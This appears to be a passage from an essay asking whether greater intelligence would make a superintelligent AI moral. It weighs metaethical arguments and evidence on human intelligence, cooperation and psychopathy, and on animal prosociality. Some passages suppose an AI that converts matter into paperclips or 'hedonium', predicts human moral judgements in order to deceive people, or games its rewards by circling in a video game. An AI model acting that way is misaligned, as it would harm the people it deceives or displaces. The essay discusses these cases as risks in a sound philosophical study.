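The second premise is also open to doubt. *Against Coercion* (2026) compares moral truths to mathematical ones, which are the same whether a human or an AI proves them. But a mind has more ways to discover its mistakes in mathematics than in morality. A machine that thinks 7 + 5 = 13 will soon contradict itself, and any bridges it designs may fall. One that thinks only paperclips matter might never contradict itself or make a false prediction. A moral realist could answer that some moral truths are obvious after careful thought, and that a better mind would see more of them. That may be true, but the machine would need some way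 of seeing them other than checking its predictions.

Many philosophers accept at least one of the disputed premises. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, cited by Dung, about 65% of specialists in metaethics (the study of what morality is) accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and 26% towards anti-realism. They were more evenly divided on internalism, with 41% for it and 45% for externalism, the view that someone can sincerely judge an act to be right without being at all motivated to do it.

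These figures don't show how many specialists accept both realism and internalism. If the two views were unrelated, we would expect about 27% to hold both (65% of 41%). But Dung thinks that moral realists are more likely to be externalists, which would make the real share smaller. Such a link would not be surprising, because if moral truths are facts that don't depend on our feelings, like the distance to the moon, it is hard to see why knowing them must move us. It is easier to explain why moral judgements move us if they express our feelings, but most people who hold that view are not moral realists.

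Häggström doubts that all three premises are true but thinks we should give that possibility some probability. Suppose you think a superintelligence has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe if any of the premises is false, and no chance if they are all true. If you also think there is a 25% chance that they are all true, your overall estimate should be 15%, so the argument from moral truth would be a reason to worry only somewhat less.

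### Would the truth be good for us?

Even a machine that always did what was right might not be safe for humans. Häggström discusses a case from Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in which the true morality is hedonistic utilitarianism, the view that only pleasure and suffering count. A superintelligence that followed it might turn all the matter it could reach into "hedonium", the arrangement of matter that produces the most pleasure per kilogram. Human brains are very inefficient by this standard, so the machine would replace us too.

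Bostrom suggested a compromise in which the machine would leave us the Milky Way and convert the other hundred billion or so galaxies. But people could arrange this only if they could choose the machine's values. A machine that had to follow the moral truth would follow it in our galaxy too. *Against Coercion* also accepts that such a machine would adopt objective values whether or not its designers wanted it to.

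Most people who hope that a superintelligence will discover morality are probably hoping that it will discover something like kindness to humans. The moral truth may be close to what we already believe, but a commenter on *If Moral Realism is true, then the Orthogonality Thesis is false*, an essay in favour of the argument, points out that if we are badly wrong about morality, the correct beliefs could look almost arbitrary to us.

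### How strong is the pull?

The usual definition of internalism is weaker than the argument needs. *Meta-ethics and AI* (2026) defines it as a necessary link between a sincere moral judgement and "at least a minimal motivation" to act on it. A machine with this motivation could still do terrible things. Like the coffee robot with a penalty for harming people, it would have a motive not to kill, but a large enough reward would outweigh it.

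Häggström therefore strengthens the third premise to say that knowing what is right compels a mind to do it. *If Moral Realism is true, then the Orthogonality Thesis is false* allows that other motives could outweigh moral ones, and concludes only that superintelligent agents are "likely to be moral".

The philosopher Richard Swinburne, writing about God, argues in *God's Moral Goodness* (2022) that an all-powerful being would know which acts are good, and that believing an act to be good already involves some motivation to do it. Humans often do wrong anyway because we have inclinations we didn't choose. An all-powerful being would have no such inclinations to outweigh even a slight moral motive, so it would always do the best act available, if there was one. Sometimes there is no best act. For example, if stars are good, God could always have made one more. In such cases, Swinburne says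 only that God would do something good.

Bowen (2012), in *Swinburne on the Perfect Goodness of God*, asked Swinburne about an earlier version of the argument that an all-knowing and perfectly free being must be perfectly good. Bowen pointed out that a being who does good acts may not do the best one, and Swinburne agreed that he needed a stronger premise. In the version he finally approved, a perfectly free being does whatever it believes to be morally best. This makes the argument valid but puts most of the conclusion into the definition of freedom. Someone who doubts that knowledge leads to goodness will also doubt that a being with no unchosen inclinations would have any reason to prefer good acts to bad ones.

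Swinburne's argument is hard to apply to a machine, because a machine would have inclinations it didn't choose. If training has made it want high scores, that desire can compete with its moral motives, as laziness competes with ours.

Murphy (2022), in *God is Not Best-Acting*, makes a different objection. Murphy accepts that God would act on any truths about what God morally ought to do, but denies that there are any. Philosophers explain in several ways why humans should look after each other. Followers of Hobbes say that we are vulnerable and depend on one another, followers of Hume point to our natural feelings, and followers of Aristotle point to what makes a good member of our species. Some followers of Kant say that each of us is only one person among others. Murphy argues that none of these is true of God, so God may have no duty to promote our welfare.

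Some of Murphy's reasoning would also apply to a superintelligence. It might depend on nobody and share none of our feelings. If Hobbes or Hume was right about where duties come from, it might then have no duties towards us, and a mind that knew all the moral truths would know that. But a superintelligence would still be one agent among others, so the Kantian explanation of duties might apply to it. Murphy also mentions the view that rational creatures are valuable in themselves, which would give every rational agent a reason to help them. This view would support the optimists most, but Murphy thinks it is too controversial to take for granted.

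### Could an all-knowing mind be evil?

Philosophers of religion have also asked whether an all-knowing, all-powerful being could be perfectly evil. *The evil-god challenge* (Collins, 2018) discusses Peter Forrest's argument that a good god is more likely. If internalism is true, a god who knows what is good will be drawn to it. If internalism is false, a god might equally well desire good or evil. So if we gave internalism an even chance of being true and considered only these two gods, the good one would be three times as likely as the evil one.

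Forrest supports the first step with our experience of temptation. When people knowingly do wrong, they usually feel that their judgement that the act is wrong works against the temptation rather than adding to it. Collins replies that this is evidence about typical humans, and that a god might be drawn to acts because they are wrong. He admits that it would be slightly simpler if all minds responded to moral judgements in the same way, which gives the good god a modest advantage.

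Weaver (2015), in *Evilism, moral rationalism, and reasons internalism*, goes further and argues that no all-knowing being could be evil by nature. According to Collins, Weaver assumes that our duties give us good reasons to act, and that any moral agent with a good reason to do something could possibly be moved by it. Weaver says "possibly" to allow for sociopaths who happen not to care, but this also allows for a superintelligence that doesn't care, as long as it could have cared. A machine that makes paperclips because of how its designers trained it is one example.

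### The amoralist

Philosophers would call the confidence trickster an amoralist, because he can tell right from wrong but doesn't care. Another amoralist might be a professor who writes brilliant papers on our duties to strangers but, on her way to lunch, steps over a man who has collapsed in the street. She knows she ought to help him, or at least would say so if asked, but she feels no urge to do it.

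Externalists see no difficulty in this case, because they think the professor makes the same moral judgement as anyone else and doesn't care about it. Internalists can accept that such a professor might exist, but they deny that she really judges that she ought to help. The philosopher R. M. Hare thought that people sometimes use moral words as if in inverted commas. When the professor says that helping is "right", she may mean only that other people call it right. Other internalists say that she hasn't fully grasped the concept of rightness.

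Dung uses this to answer the argument from moral truth. In his view, internalism defines what counts as a sincere moral judgement but doesn't predict how anyone will behave. Similarly, the rule that bachelors are unmarried doesn't stop a bachelor from marrying, but only means that he is no longer a bachelor once he does. If a superintelligence says that killing is wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips, internalism implies only that it wasn't making a sincere moral judgement, which Dung says "is not comforting".

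His reply shows that the argument uses the word "know" in two ways. If knowing what is right means being able to say what it is and explain why, a superintelligence would probably know it, but the professor also knows it and isn't moved. If it means making a judgement that necessarily moves you, the third premise is true by definition, but we no longer have reason to think intelligence is enough for such knowledge.

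Dung accepts a very strong form of internalism, which makes his own case harder. Many internalists say only that a moral judgement motivates people who are psychologically normal or practically rational. A superintelligence might not be psychologically normal, and the dispute is about whether its rationality would include caring about morality.

An optimist could still argue that if Swinburne is right that you can't have the concept of goodness without feeling drawn to what is good, then an amoral machine lacks that concept. It would be odd to call a mind superintelligent if it lacked a concept that most six-year-olds have.

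But the machine might not need that idea to be powerful. A colour-blind man with a good instrument for measuring light could sort paints more accurately than any painter, without seeing red as a painter does. In the same way, a machine could predict exactly what people will call wrong, and use this to persuade or deceive them, without judging anything wrong itself. Bostrom makes a similar point in a passage quoted in *the domain of orthogonality*: even if fully understanding moral facts would move anyone to act on them, an agent could be superb at achieving its goals but lack some faculty that full understanding requires. *Orthogonality Analysis and Metaethics* notes that Bostrom doesn't think his thesis depends on Hume's theory of motivation.

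### Can reason change what a mind wants?

Some critics of the orthogonality thesis argue, without relying on the meaning of "moral judgement", that a mind can discover by reasoning which goals are worth having, and that it will then change its own goals. They might say that Parfit's man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays would give up this preference if he became rational enough, and that a superintelligence would likewise eventually see that making paperclips is pointless.

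Dung's point about sincere judgements doesn't answer these critics, because they are predicting how thinking will affect a mind, and their prediction doesn't depend on what we call its thoughts. Dung's argument against them is that a paperclip machine would judge any new goal by its present one. But this assumes that only the goals a mind already has can motivate it, which is roughly Hume's view and is what the critics deny.

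Parfit's example supports the critics less than it first appears to. The man has no false beliefs. He knows that pain on Tuesday will hurt him as much as pain on Wednesday, and that the days of the week are only a human convention. Learning more facts or planning better wouldn't change his preference. If that preference is irrational, as Parfit thought, then avoiding it takes a further ability to see what is worth caring about. A superintelligence might have this ability, but being excellent at science and strategy doesn't guarantee it.

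The critics can reply that humans do seem to change their final goals by thinking about them. Someone raised to care only about her own family may decide, after years of reading and arguing, that strangers matter just as much. One of Dung's two answers is that our true final goals may be basic drives, such as the desires for food and air, which we don't give up through reflection. This seems too narrow, because people go on hunger strike for causes they came to believe in, and it would be strange to call such a cause only a means to food.

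His other answer is more convincing. Many AI systems learn by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns to behave in ways that increase a numerical reward. The designers choose the reward separately, so even a very capable system can learn to pursue a silly one. Programs playing video games have learned to move in circles forever because this earned more points than playing properly. If the reward determines a machine's final goals, then those goals don't come from its reasoning, even if ours sometimes do.

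A woman who comes to care about strangers may have wanted to be fair from the start and only realised later what fairness required. A machine with some concern for fairness might improve in the same way, but one that had only ever cared about paperclips would have no such concern to develop.

Dung admits he can't rule out a connection between broad abilities and particular goals. A program can learn to play one game with almost any reward, but perhaps only some rewards can train a machine to do nearly everything well. He thinks anyone who wants to refute the orthogonality thesis should try to show that a mind needs certain goals to learn certain abilities.

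### Learning facts and values together

Work by Peter Railton comes close to meeting that challenge. In *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial* (2020), he defines sensitivity to ethical concerns as a reliable ability to detect ethically relevant features of a situation and "respond appropriately" to them. In a passage that Dung quotes, Railton suggests that if this sensitivity and the ability to respond properly to evidence depend on each other, engineers might be unable to remove a machine's ethical sensitivity without seriously damaging its general intelligence.

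Railton bases part of his reasoning on research on animals. In an abstract for the conference *The Descent of Moral Sentiment* (2016), he says that foraging animals build models of their surroundings that include both what is likely to happen and how good or bad it would be. Heylighen makes a similar claim about how animals evolved, but Railton is describing what an animal learns during its own life. He proposes treating moral learning as part of this general kind of learning rather than as a set of inherited rules.

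This makes it plausible that a capable machine would learn about value as well as fact. But a foraging animal learns what is good and bad for itself, while a machine that deals with people also needs to know what is good and bad for them. It could learn this as just another fact about them, as a confidence trickster does. So the machine would have good reason to develop the first half of the ability Railton describes, which is detecting what matters to others, but not necessarily the second, which is responding to it as a decent person would.

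Railton could answer that the two halves develop together. A child who is indifferent to other people's distress may pay less attention to it and so understand it less well. For a human with limited time and attention, caring about people may be the easiest way to learn about them. A machine that reads millions of accounts of distress and is rewarded for each accurate prediction has a reason other than caring to pay attention. Engineers could test Railton's idea by training a capable model to stop responding to moral considerations and then checking whether it got worse at other things.

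### Feeling someone else's pain

Pearce argues for a closer connection between understanding and caring. People with mirror-touch synaesthesia feel a touch on their own bodies when they see someone else being touched. Pearce imagines a superintelligence with a far more powerful version of this ability, which would feel your pain as its own and so couldn't hurt you for fun.

Pearce thinks that a mind without this ability lacks knowledge as well as kindness. If how pain feels is part of what pain is, someone who knows every fact about your nerves but not how your headache feels doesn't fully understand your headache. By this standard, even ordinary people are "quasi-sociopaths", because we barely feel the pain of strangers. Natural selection favoured minds that treat themselves as the centre of the world, and Pearce thinks this is a mistake about reality that a superintelligence would correct.

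The argument has some force, because being in pain seems to teach us something that no textbook could. But a commenter, G Gordon Worley III, objects that it depends on the superintelligence understanding other minds by reusing the parts of itself that produce its own feelings, as humans may do. A machine could instead use millions of dental records to predict how badly a cracked tooth will hurt and what the patient will do about it, without ever having anything like a toothache.

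In reply, another commenter accepts that an unfeeling machine could take over the world, but says it wouldn't be a "full-spectrum" superintelligence because it wouldn't understand every point of view. Pearce also accepts that an unconscious machine could convert the world's matter into something heavenly or hellish without knowing what it was doing. So his conclusion holds only for minds that can feel what others feel, and a company could build an extremely powerful machine that can't.

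Even a machine that felt our pain might not treat us well. It would want the pain to stop, but it could numb itself, look away or painlessly kill everyone who suffers. People also do things they know will hurt. The drinker in Socrates' example may know from last Sunday exactly how a hangover feels and still order another drink. Pearce could say that the drinker would stop if he felt tomorrow's headache now. He probably would, but because of the headache itself rather than his knowledge of it.

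### How Yudkowsky changed his mind

Eliezer Yudkowsky once believed something close to the argument from moral truth. As a teenager in the 1990s, he wanted people to build a superintelligence as quickly as possible, because he thought that if anything was truly worth doing, a mind much smarter than ours would find out what it was and do it. In a 1996 essay, he wrote that our only responsibility was to create something smarter than ourselves and any later problems were not ours to solve.

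He also had an answer for people who doubted that there were any moral truths. If nothing was truly worth doing, he reasoned, we would lose nothing by building the machine. He left out the possibility that we might still care what happens to us even if there are no moral truths. A mother who stopped believing in objective morality would still be horrified if a machine killed her child.

By the time he wrote *Creating Friendly AI* in 2001, Yudkowsky thought that programmers would have to design a machine to be friendly. He gave up the rest of his earlier view over the next few years, and in 2008 he described it in a series of blog posts as a serious mistake. He had come to see intelligence as the power to steer the world towards a target, and he saw no reason why a mind that was better at steering would choose a better target.

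## Are more intelligent people kinder?

If greater intelligence tended to give a mind better goals, we would expect some sign of it in people, who vary widely in intelligence. Researchers have compared people's test scores with their criminal records, their willingness to cooperate and their callousness. More intelligent people come out somewhat better on average, but many of the differences are small, and some seem to come from foresight rather than kindness.

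### Crime

*Is the Association between General Cognitive Ability and Violent Crime* (Frisell, Pawitan and Långström, 2012) linked the intelligence scores of 700,514 Swedish men to court records. Most men of that generation took the test at about 18 because military service was compulsory. Scores were on a nine-point scale with an average of 5. In a large subset of brothers, men with no violent conviction averaged 5.2 and men with at least one averaged 3.8, a fairly large gap (d = 0.58 to 0.72, depending on the kind of brothers). If the scores followed bell curves, a man without a violent conviction would outscore a man with one in about two-thirds of random pairs.

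The link between test scores and crime barely weakened, from −0.19 to −0.18 on the researchers' scale, when they allowed for family income, growing up with a single mother and the size of the town. This suggests that poverty explains little of the link, even though it can both lower a child's test scores and push him towards crime.

These are crude measures of a childhood, so the researchers also compared full brothers who grew up together, who share much more. The brother with the lower score was still more likely to have a conviction, but the link was only about half as strong, at −0.10. Part of this drop comes from random errors in the test, which make up more of the difference between brothers because their scores tend to be similar. Frisell and colleagues estimated that these errors alone would have weakened the link to between −0.14 and −0.17. So roughly 60% to 70% of the link remains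 after allowing for what brothers share.

That remainder may not be due to intelligence either. Brothers can differ in impulsiveness, for example, and impulsive people may do worse on tests and commit more crimes. Schooling is even harder to allow for, because struggling at school may lead a boy to crime, but getting into trouble may also lead him to skip lessons and so do worse on the test. Some earlier studies found a weaker link after adjusting for school performance. But if low intelligence leads to crime partly through failure at school, this adjustment removes some of the effect the researchers wanted to measure.

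Clever criminals may also be better at avoiding conviction. Frisell and colleagues think it likely that less intelligent offenders are easier to identify and do worse under interrogation, which would exaggerate the link between lower intelligence and crime. This probably doesn't explain the whole link, because studies that ask people about their own crimes have also found one.

Staying out of prison is a low standard of kindness. A selfish man who thinks ahead can see that robbing a shop is a poor way to make money, and if he is clever he probably has better-paid options.

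### Cooperation

Economists often study cooperation with a game called the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each decide whether to cooperate or defect without knowing what the other will do. Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2016), in *Intelligence, Personality and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, used these payoffs:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | You get 48, partner gets 48 | You get 12, partner gets 50 |
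| You defect | You get 50, partner gets 12 | You get 25, partner gets 25 |

Whatever your partner does, you get more by defecting. But if both of you reason this way, you each get 25 instead of 48. When the same two people play repeatedly, a player who defects for a quick gain may lose the partner's cooperation in later rounds.

*Are smarter groups more cooperative?* (Jones, 2008) reviewed repeated games run at American universities between 1959 and 2003. Students cooperated 5% to 8% more often for every additional 100 points in their university's average score on the SAT, an admissions test. But Jones compared universities, not individuals, and universities with high scores differ from others in many ways. Their students may be richer, for example, or more used to trusting each other.

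Proto and colleagues avoided some of these problems by sorting students at a single university. In one set of sessions, higher scorers on a puzzle test played only with each other, and so did lower scorers. The researchers didn't tell the students how the groups were formed. After each round, the game with the same partner had a 75% chance of continuing. Both groups cooperated about equally often at first. The higher scorers eventually cooperated 80% to 90% of the time, while the lower scorers stayed at about 40%.

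The higher scorers don't seem to have cared more about their partners. When the researchers cut the chance of another round to 50%, both groups rarely cooperated, apart from one unusual session. The groups also gave similar answers when asked whether they had cooperated because it was right or because it made them feel nice. In another game, where nobody could gain by letting a partner down, both groups quickly learned to cooperate.

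The difference seems to lie in planning. With a 75% chance of another round, a game lasts four rounds on average, so two players who always cooperate can expect 192 points each. If you defect at the start and your partner responds by defecting for the rest of the game, you get 50 points and then 25 in each of about three more rounds, or 125 in total. You gain 2 points in the first round but lose 69 later. Lower scorers made this mistake more often, defecting just after a round in which both players had cooperated.

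With a 50% chance of another round, the same calculation gives 96 points for cooperating and 75 for defecting, so defecting loses you much less. Trusting a partner who always defects loses you 13 points in either version. If every partner either always defects or cooperates until someone defects, trust is worthwhile when at least 16% of partners are the cooperative kind in the longer game, or at least 38% in the shorter one. A player who cared only about points would therefore be more willing to cooperate in the longer game, as the higher scorers were.

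Jones gives a similar explanation in the magazine Evonomics, arguing that people with higher IQs tend to be more patient and better at working out what game they are playing. This ability can also make people less cooperative. *Intelligent people defect more in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma game* reports that more intelligent people were more likely to defect when they would play only once. A benevolent player might well cooperate even then, since she could give up 2 points to give a cooperative partner 36.

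More intelligent people may also treat less able partners differently. In *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues told players how intelligent their partners were. In the prisoner's dilemma, the more intelligent players trusted less able partners less, and cooperation fell. In another game, both players gain by agreeing but prefer different agreements. In one version of it, the more intelligent players tried to force the agreement they preferred. This is a little worrying, because everyone would be a less able partner to a superintelligence.

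Charity is better evidence of caring, because donors usually get little in return beyond gratitude or a good reputation. *Mindfulness may be associated with less prosocial engagement among high intelligence individuals* cites research in which people with greater verbal ability were more likely to give to charity and gave more, even after the researchers controlled for income, wealth, education, health and personality. These people may care more about strangers, but they may also find it easier to understand a distant problem and see how their money would help.

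### The brilliant psychopath

Hannibal Lecter, a murderer in *The Silence of the Lambs*, is a psychopath and a genius. The psychiatrist Hervey Cleckley, who developed the first formal criteria for psychopathy, also linked it to high intelligence. *Psychopathy, intelligence and emotional responding in a non-forensic sample* quotes his description of the psychopath as "usually more clever than the average person".

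*A Meta-Analytic Review of the Dark Triad-Intelligence Connection* (O'Boyle, Forsyth and colleagues, 2013) combined 48 samples, with a total of 10,313 people, to test whether more intelligent people tend to be more psychopathic, narcissistic or Machiavellian (willing to manipulate others). It also tested the opposite idea, that people manipulate others to make up for being less intelligent. It found little support for either idea, as the average correlations between these traits and intelligence ranged from −0.05 to 0.03, where 0 means no relationship and 1 or −1 a perfect one.

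O'Boyle and colleagues left out prisoners and psychiatric patients, who may include many of the most psychopathic people. *Untangling intelligence, psychopathy, antisocial personality disorder, & conduct problems* (Sánchez de Ribera, Kavish and colleagues, 2019) included them. It reviewed 94 studies covering 46,784 people and found a correlation of −0.07 between intelligence and psychopathy. If both traits followed bell curves, the more intelligent of two random people would be the less psychopathic one about 52% of the time.

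This average combines two small effects that partly cancel out. More intelligent people scored slightly higher on the part of psychopathy that includes charm, lying and manipulation (0.14), though the evidence for this was fairly weak. They scored slightly lower on the part that includes a lack of empathy and remorse (−0.16). The second result is the most relevant here because it comes closest to measuring not caring about others. It suggests that the more intelligent of two people is less callous about 55% of the time.

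A newer review, *General Intelligence and the Dark Triad* (Michels, 2022), found even less of a link. Across 143 studies, intelligence had no meaningful relationship with psychopathy, narcissism or Machiavellianism, apart from a small negative correlation with the impulsive and antisocial side of psychopathy. Clearer Thinking, a website about reasoning, reports stronger links, including a correlation of −0.24 between IQ and sadism, but its single sample of 701 people is much weaker evidence than 143 studies.

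Many of these studies rely on people describing themselves. An intelligent manipulator may know not to admit that he enjoys using people, so the studies could make intelligent people look kinder than they are.

### Ethics professors and their students

Ethics professors seem to behave no better than other philosophers, which is evidence that a better understanding of morality doesn't make people behave better. In *The Behavior of Ethicists*, Schwitzgebel and Rust (2014) compared the two groups on 17 measures, such as whether they voted, answered students' emails, paid conference fees and shut doors quietly during talks. Ethicists fell short in 20.8% of the observations and other philosophers in 21.1%. One of the few clear differences was unfavorable to ethicists, because obscure ethics books were more likely to be missing from university libraries than other philosophy books.

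Ethicists' views on eating meat were stricter than their behaviour. In a survey, 60% of ethicists rated regularly eating mammals as morally bad, compared with 45% of other philosophers and 19% of professors in other subjects. Yet 37% of ethicists had eaten mammal meat at their last evening meal, compared with 33% of other philosophers and 45% of the other professors. Some ethicists do seem to act on their views, since 27% said they never ate mammals, a higher share than in either other group.

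If years of expert moral reasoning greatly improved people's behaviour, some of the improvement should probably have shown up in these comparisons. But most of the measures concern everyday courtesy and civic duty, and we can't infer much about intelligence in general, since the professors in the other groups were presumably just as clever. Ethicists also needn't be amoralists to behave this way, because most of us fall short of our own standards.

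Schwitzgebel therefore expected that teaching students about the ethics of meat would not change what they ate. His colleagues Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer, the philosopher famous for defending vegetarianism, expected that it would. The three tested this in *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?* (2020) with 1,332 students in four large philosophy classes. Some students read an article against eating meat, discussed it for 50 minutes and could watch a video about factory farms. The others did the same on the topic of giving to charity.

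The researchers then examined 13,642 campus food receipts from 495 of the students. After the lesson on meat, the share of purchases of at least $4.99 that contained meat fell from 52% to 45%. Among students who had studied charity, it stayed at 52%. But when the researchers gave students vouchers for one campus restaurant, about 90% of those who used them bought meat or fish, whichever lesson they had taken.

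The students who took the lesson on meat may have responded to the video or to their instructors, who were all vegetarians, rather than to the argument. In a follow-up study, *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics*, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2023) used instructors with various diets and showed the video to only half the students. Meat purchases fell again, from 51% to 42%, though the researchers had receipts from only 113 of these students. They also describe an experiment at another college in which a lesson on climate and health reduced meat purchases by about four percentage points, but the effect disappeared by the end of the year.

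So a moral argument can probably change what some people do, at least for a while. But it may work only on people who already care about something mentioned in the argument. The article on meat argues that the pleasure of eating it doesn't justify the animals' suffering, which gives readers a reason to stop only if they care about suffering. Even then, a good argument can fail. Students who read Singer's case for giving to charity instead of buying luxuries were less likely than the other students to say they would avoid luxuries.

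### Did reason widen the circle?

Singer has also argued that reasoning made humanity as a whole more moral. In *The Expanding Circle* (1981), he suggests that evolution first gave our ancestors concern for their relatives and for others who helped them. Once people could reason, they had to defend their actions to the rest of the group. Saying "It's good for me" wouldn't persuade the others, so they had to give reasons that applied to everyone. Someone who accepts that her neighbour's pain matters as much as her own will struggle to explain why a foreigner's or an animal's pain matters less. Singer compares reasoning to an escalator because it may take people further than they planned to go.

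Pinker develops this argument in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011). He points to the abolition of slavery and judicial torture, and to a huge fall in murder rates in Europe since the Middle Ages. Average scores on intelligence tests rose during the twentieth century, and he suggests that better abstract reasoning helped people take a stranger's point of view. But people also became richer, safer and more likely to live under stable governments, so it is hard to tell how much reasoning contributed to these changes.

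Some educated people have used their abilities to commit terrible crimes. In January 1942, 15 senior Nazi officials, eight of them with doctorates, met at Wannsee, near Berlin, to coordinate the murder of Europe's Jews. The Holocaust was a failure of reason, as Pinker could argue, because Nazi beliefs about Jews were absurd. But these men were intelligent enough to see through those beliefs and didn't, and their intelligence made them better at organising murder. Moral expertise doesn't seem to have protected people either, since Schwitzgebel and Rust found no sign that ethicists in 1930s Germany were less likely than other professors to join the Nazi party.

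Singer would probably agree that our treatment of animals is an even harder case for his theory. According to figures in the follow-up study of students, if Americans ate 3% less meat, the industry would raise and kill about 256 million fewer land animals a year. This implies a total of about 8.5 billion a year, almost all of them in factory farms. Intensive farming spread in the same century that test scores rose. Most people who buy its products aren't cruel, and many would be upset to watch a pig die, but they give the animals' welfare very little weight when they choose what to eat.

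Humans are the only animals that give up meat out of concern for other species. A lion can't wonder whether it is wrong to eat zebras. Intelligence seems to make such concern possible, though not common.

Singer's argument also starts with creatures who already care about somebody and need to justify themselves to others. A superintelligence might do neither. We can accuse a man who loves only his own children of drawing an arbitrary line between people, but we can't accuse a machine that cares about nobody of this, because it already treats everyone equally.

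### What humans can't tell us about other minds

The evidence suggests that more intelligent people are slightly less callous on average, and noticeably better at avoiding violent crime and at cooperating when they benefit from it. But even a much stronger link among humans would be a poor guide to other kinds of minds. *Higher intelligence correlates with greater cooperation*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes this point about Jones's results, which come entirely from humans and so are not evidence about aliens or machines that lack our motivations.

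Suppose that the good someone does roughly equals how much she cares about others multiplied by how skilled she is at helping them. If she cares at a level of 5 and her skill rises from 4 to 8, the good she does rises from 20 to 40. Almost all humans care about others at least a little, because we inherit similar capacities for sympathy, guilt and affection. Researchers who studied only humans would therefore find that more skilled people do more good, and might conclude that skill produces goodness. But a mind that didn't care about others would do no good however skilled it became, and one that wanted to hurt people would do more harm as its skill increased.

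We therefore can't infer from the human pattern that a mind without human emotions would care about others, though it might care for some other reason.

People with psychopathic personalities feel less empathy and remorse than most of us, so they are probably the nearest human example of a being without benevolence. More intelligent people are usually less violent, but Frisell and colleagues mention clinical studies suggesting that the reverse may be true in this group. The evidence is limited, but it is what we would expect if intelligence mostly helps people get what they already want.

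## Do intelligence and cooperation evolve together?

Chimpanzees are much cleverer than marmosets, South American monkeys small enough to sit in your hand. But in an experiment where animals could give food to others and get nothing back, marmosets were more generous than chimpanzees. How helpful an animal is seems to depend more on how it lives than on how clever it is.

### Pulling a handle for someone else

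Burkart, Allon and colleagues (2014), in *The evolutionary origin of human hyper-cooperation*, gave the same test to 24 groups from 15 primate species, including lemurs, capuchin monkeys, chimpanzees and human children. The experimenters put a treat on a board outside the cage. An animal could bring the board within the group's reach by pulling a handle, but the board slid away if the animal let go, and the handle was too far from the treat for the animal to hold one and take the other. So the animal that pulled could only get the treat for another member of its group.

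An animal might pull the handle just because it enjoys pulling, so the researchers also ran sessions with no food on the board. They counted only food from animals that pulled significantly more when there was food to give. In groups that kept giving, they later blocked the food with a grid to see whether the animals would gradually stop pulling once nobody could eat it. They based their main results on the last two of five sessions, when every animal had had plenty of time to learn that it would get nothing for itself.

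The lion-tailed macaques gave no food in those sessions, while a group of lion tamarins, small monkeys related to marmosets, gave food in 98.6% of trials in its last session. The best predictor of these differences was how much care the young of a species get from animals other than their mother. Marmosets and tamarins share this care and bring food to each other's infants. Wild ape mothers refuse to let others hold their babies, according to Natural History's *Meet the Alloparents*.

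Burkart and colleagues used brain size as a rough measure of intelligence. Among the nonhuman species, those with larger brains gave slightly less food, but this link disappeared once the researchers accounted for shared care. They compared the two explanations using the Akaike information criterion, which is lower for statistical models that fit the data better without being too complicated. Shared care scored 19.9 points lower than brain size. By the usual formula, e^(19.9/2), the data support shared care about 21,000 times as strongly. The result is less certain than that ratio suggests, because it comes from one test of 14 species, most of them represented by a single captive group.

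The children gave about as much as we would expect from a species that shares childcare. Burkart and colleagues suggest that our ancestors became more helpful when they started raising children together, and that this helpfulness combined with an ape's intelligence to produce teaching and language. If so, cooperation helped make humans clever, rather than the reverse. But researchers still disagree about how far humans resemble marmosets in this respect.

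The idea is also hard to test in primates because extensive shared care occurs in only two groups of them, humans and the marmoset family. Marmosets and tamarins might all be helpful because they inherited helpfulness from the same ancestor, whatever first made that ancestor helpful.

### Crows and parrots

Birds offer a better test, because shared care evolved separately in several bird families. Horn, Bugnyar and colleagues (2020), in *Sex-specific effects of cooperative breeding and colonial nesting on prosociality in corvids*, adapted the task for 72 birds from the crow family. A bird could land on a perch that tipped a seesaw and rolled food towards another bird. Brucks, Dam and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the drivers of inter- and intraspecific differences in prosociality*, gave the task to four species of parrot.

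| Species | Do other birds help the parents? | Trials in which a bird gave food |
|---|---|---|
| Azure-winged magpie | Yes | 98% and 64% (two groups) |
| Eclectus parrot | Yes | 98% |
| Carrion crow | Yes | 57% |
| Blue-headed macaw | No | 94% |
| Galah | No | 78% |
| New Caledonian crow | Probably not | 70% and 0% (two groups) |
| Jackdaw | No | 33% |
| African grey parrot | No | 25% |
| Common raven | No | 21% |
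| Large-billed crow | No | 16% |
| Rook | No | 2% |
| Siberian jay | No | 0% and 0% (two groups) |

The figures for the crow family leave out birds that landed on the perch just as often when they couldn't help anyone, so they aren't exactly comparable with those for parrots. Still, every species with shared care gave food in more than half of trials, while the others ranged from 0% to 94%. In the crow family, shared care mainly predicted how helpful females were, and colony nesting predicted how helpful males were. The overall result was no longer reliable when Horn and colleagues left out the jackdaws, so the evidence is a little fragile.

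Intelligence doesn't explain the differences in the table well. New Caledonian crows are famous for making tools, but one of the two groups tested gave food in 70% of trials and the other never did.

The parrots' behaviour also depends so much on the test that we can't decide from a single experiment that one species is kind and another selfish. In 2020, Désirée Brucks and Auguste von Bayern published an experiment in which one parrot had ten tokens that only its neighbour could exchange for food. African greys passed tokens to their neighbours, and blue-headed macaws did not. The Conversation's *African grey parrots help each other in times of need* reports that when the birds swapped roles, the greys gave more tokens to partners who had given them more. Yet on the seesaw the macaws were generous and the greys were not. Brucks and colleagues suspect that a few dominant greys kept the others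 away from the food. When they repeated the test some weeks later, the greys gave food in 82.5% of trials.

A clever parrot could also look extremely generous while mostly trying to get food for itself. In every session, a few trials let the bird on the perch get its own food. Two eclectus parrots and two galahs worked out that they could make these trials come sooner by repeatedly stepping onto the perch. Excluding these birds, the eclectus parrots gave food in about 49% of all trials instead of 99%.

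### Are bonobos the kind apes?

Chimpanzees and bonobos are about equally intelligent and equally closely related to us. Wild chimpanzees sometimes kill members of neighbouring groups, whereas bonobos from different groups often spend time together peacefully. The usual explanation is that bonobos' food is more plentiful and more evenly spread, and they don't have to compete with gorillas for it. Females can then stay together and form alliances against aggressive males, and they may also prefer gentler mates. Over many generations, this would make males less aggressive, a process researchers call self-domestication.

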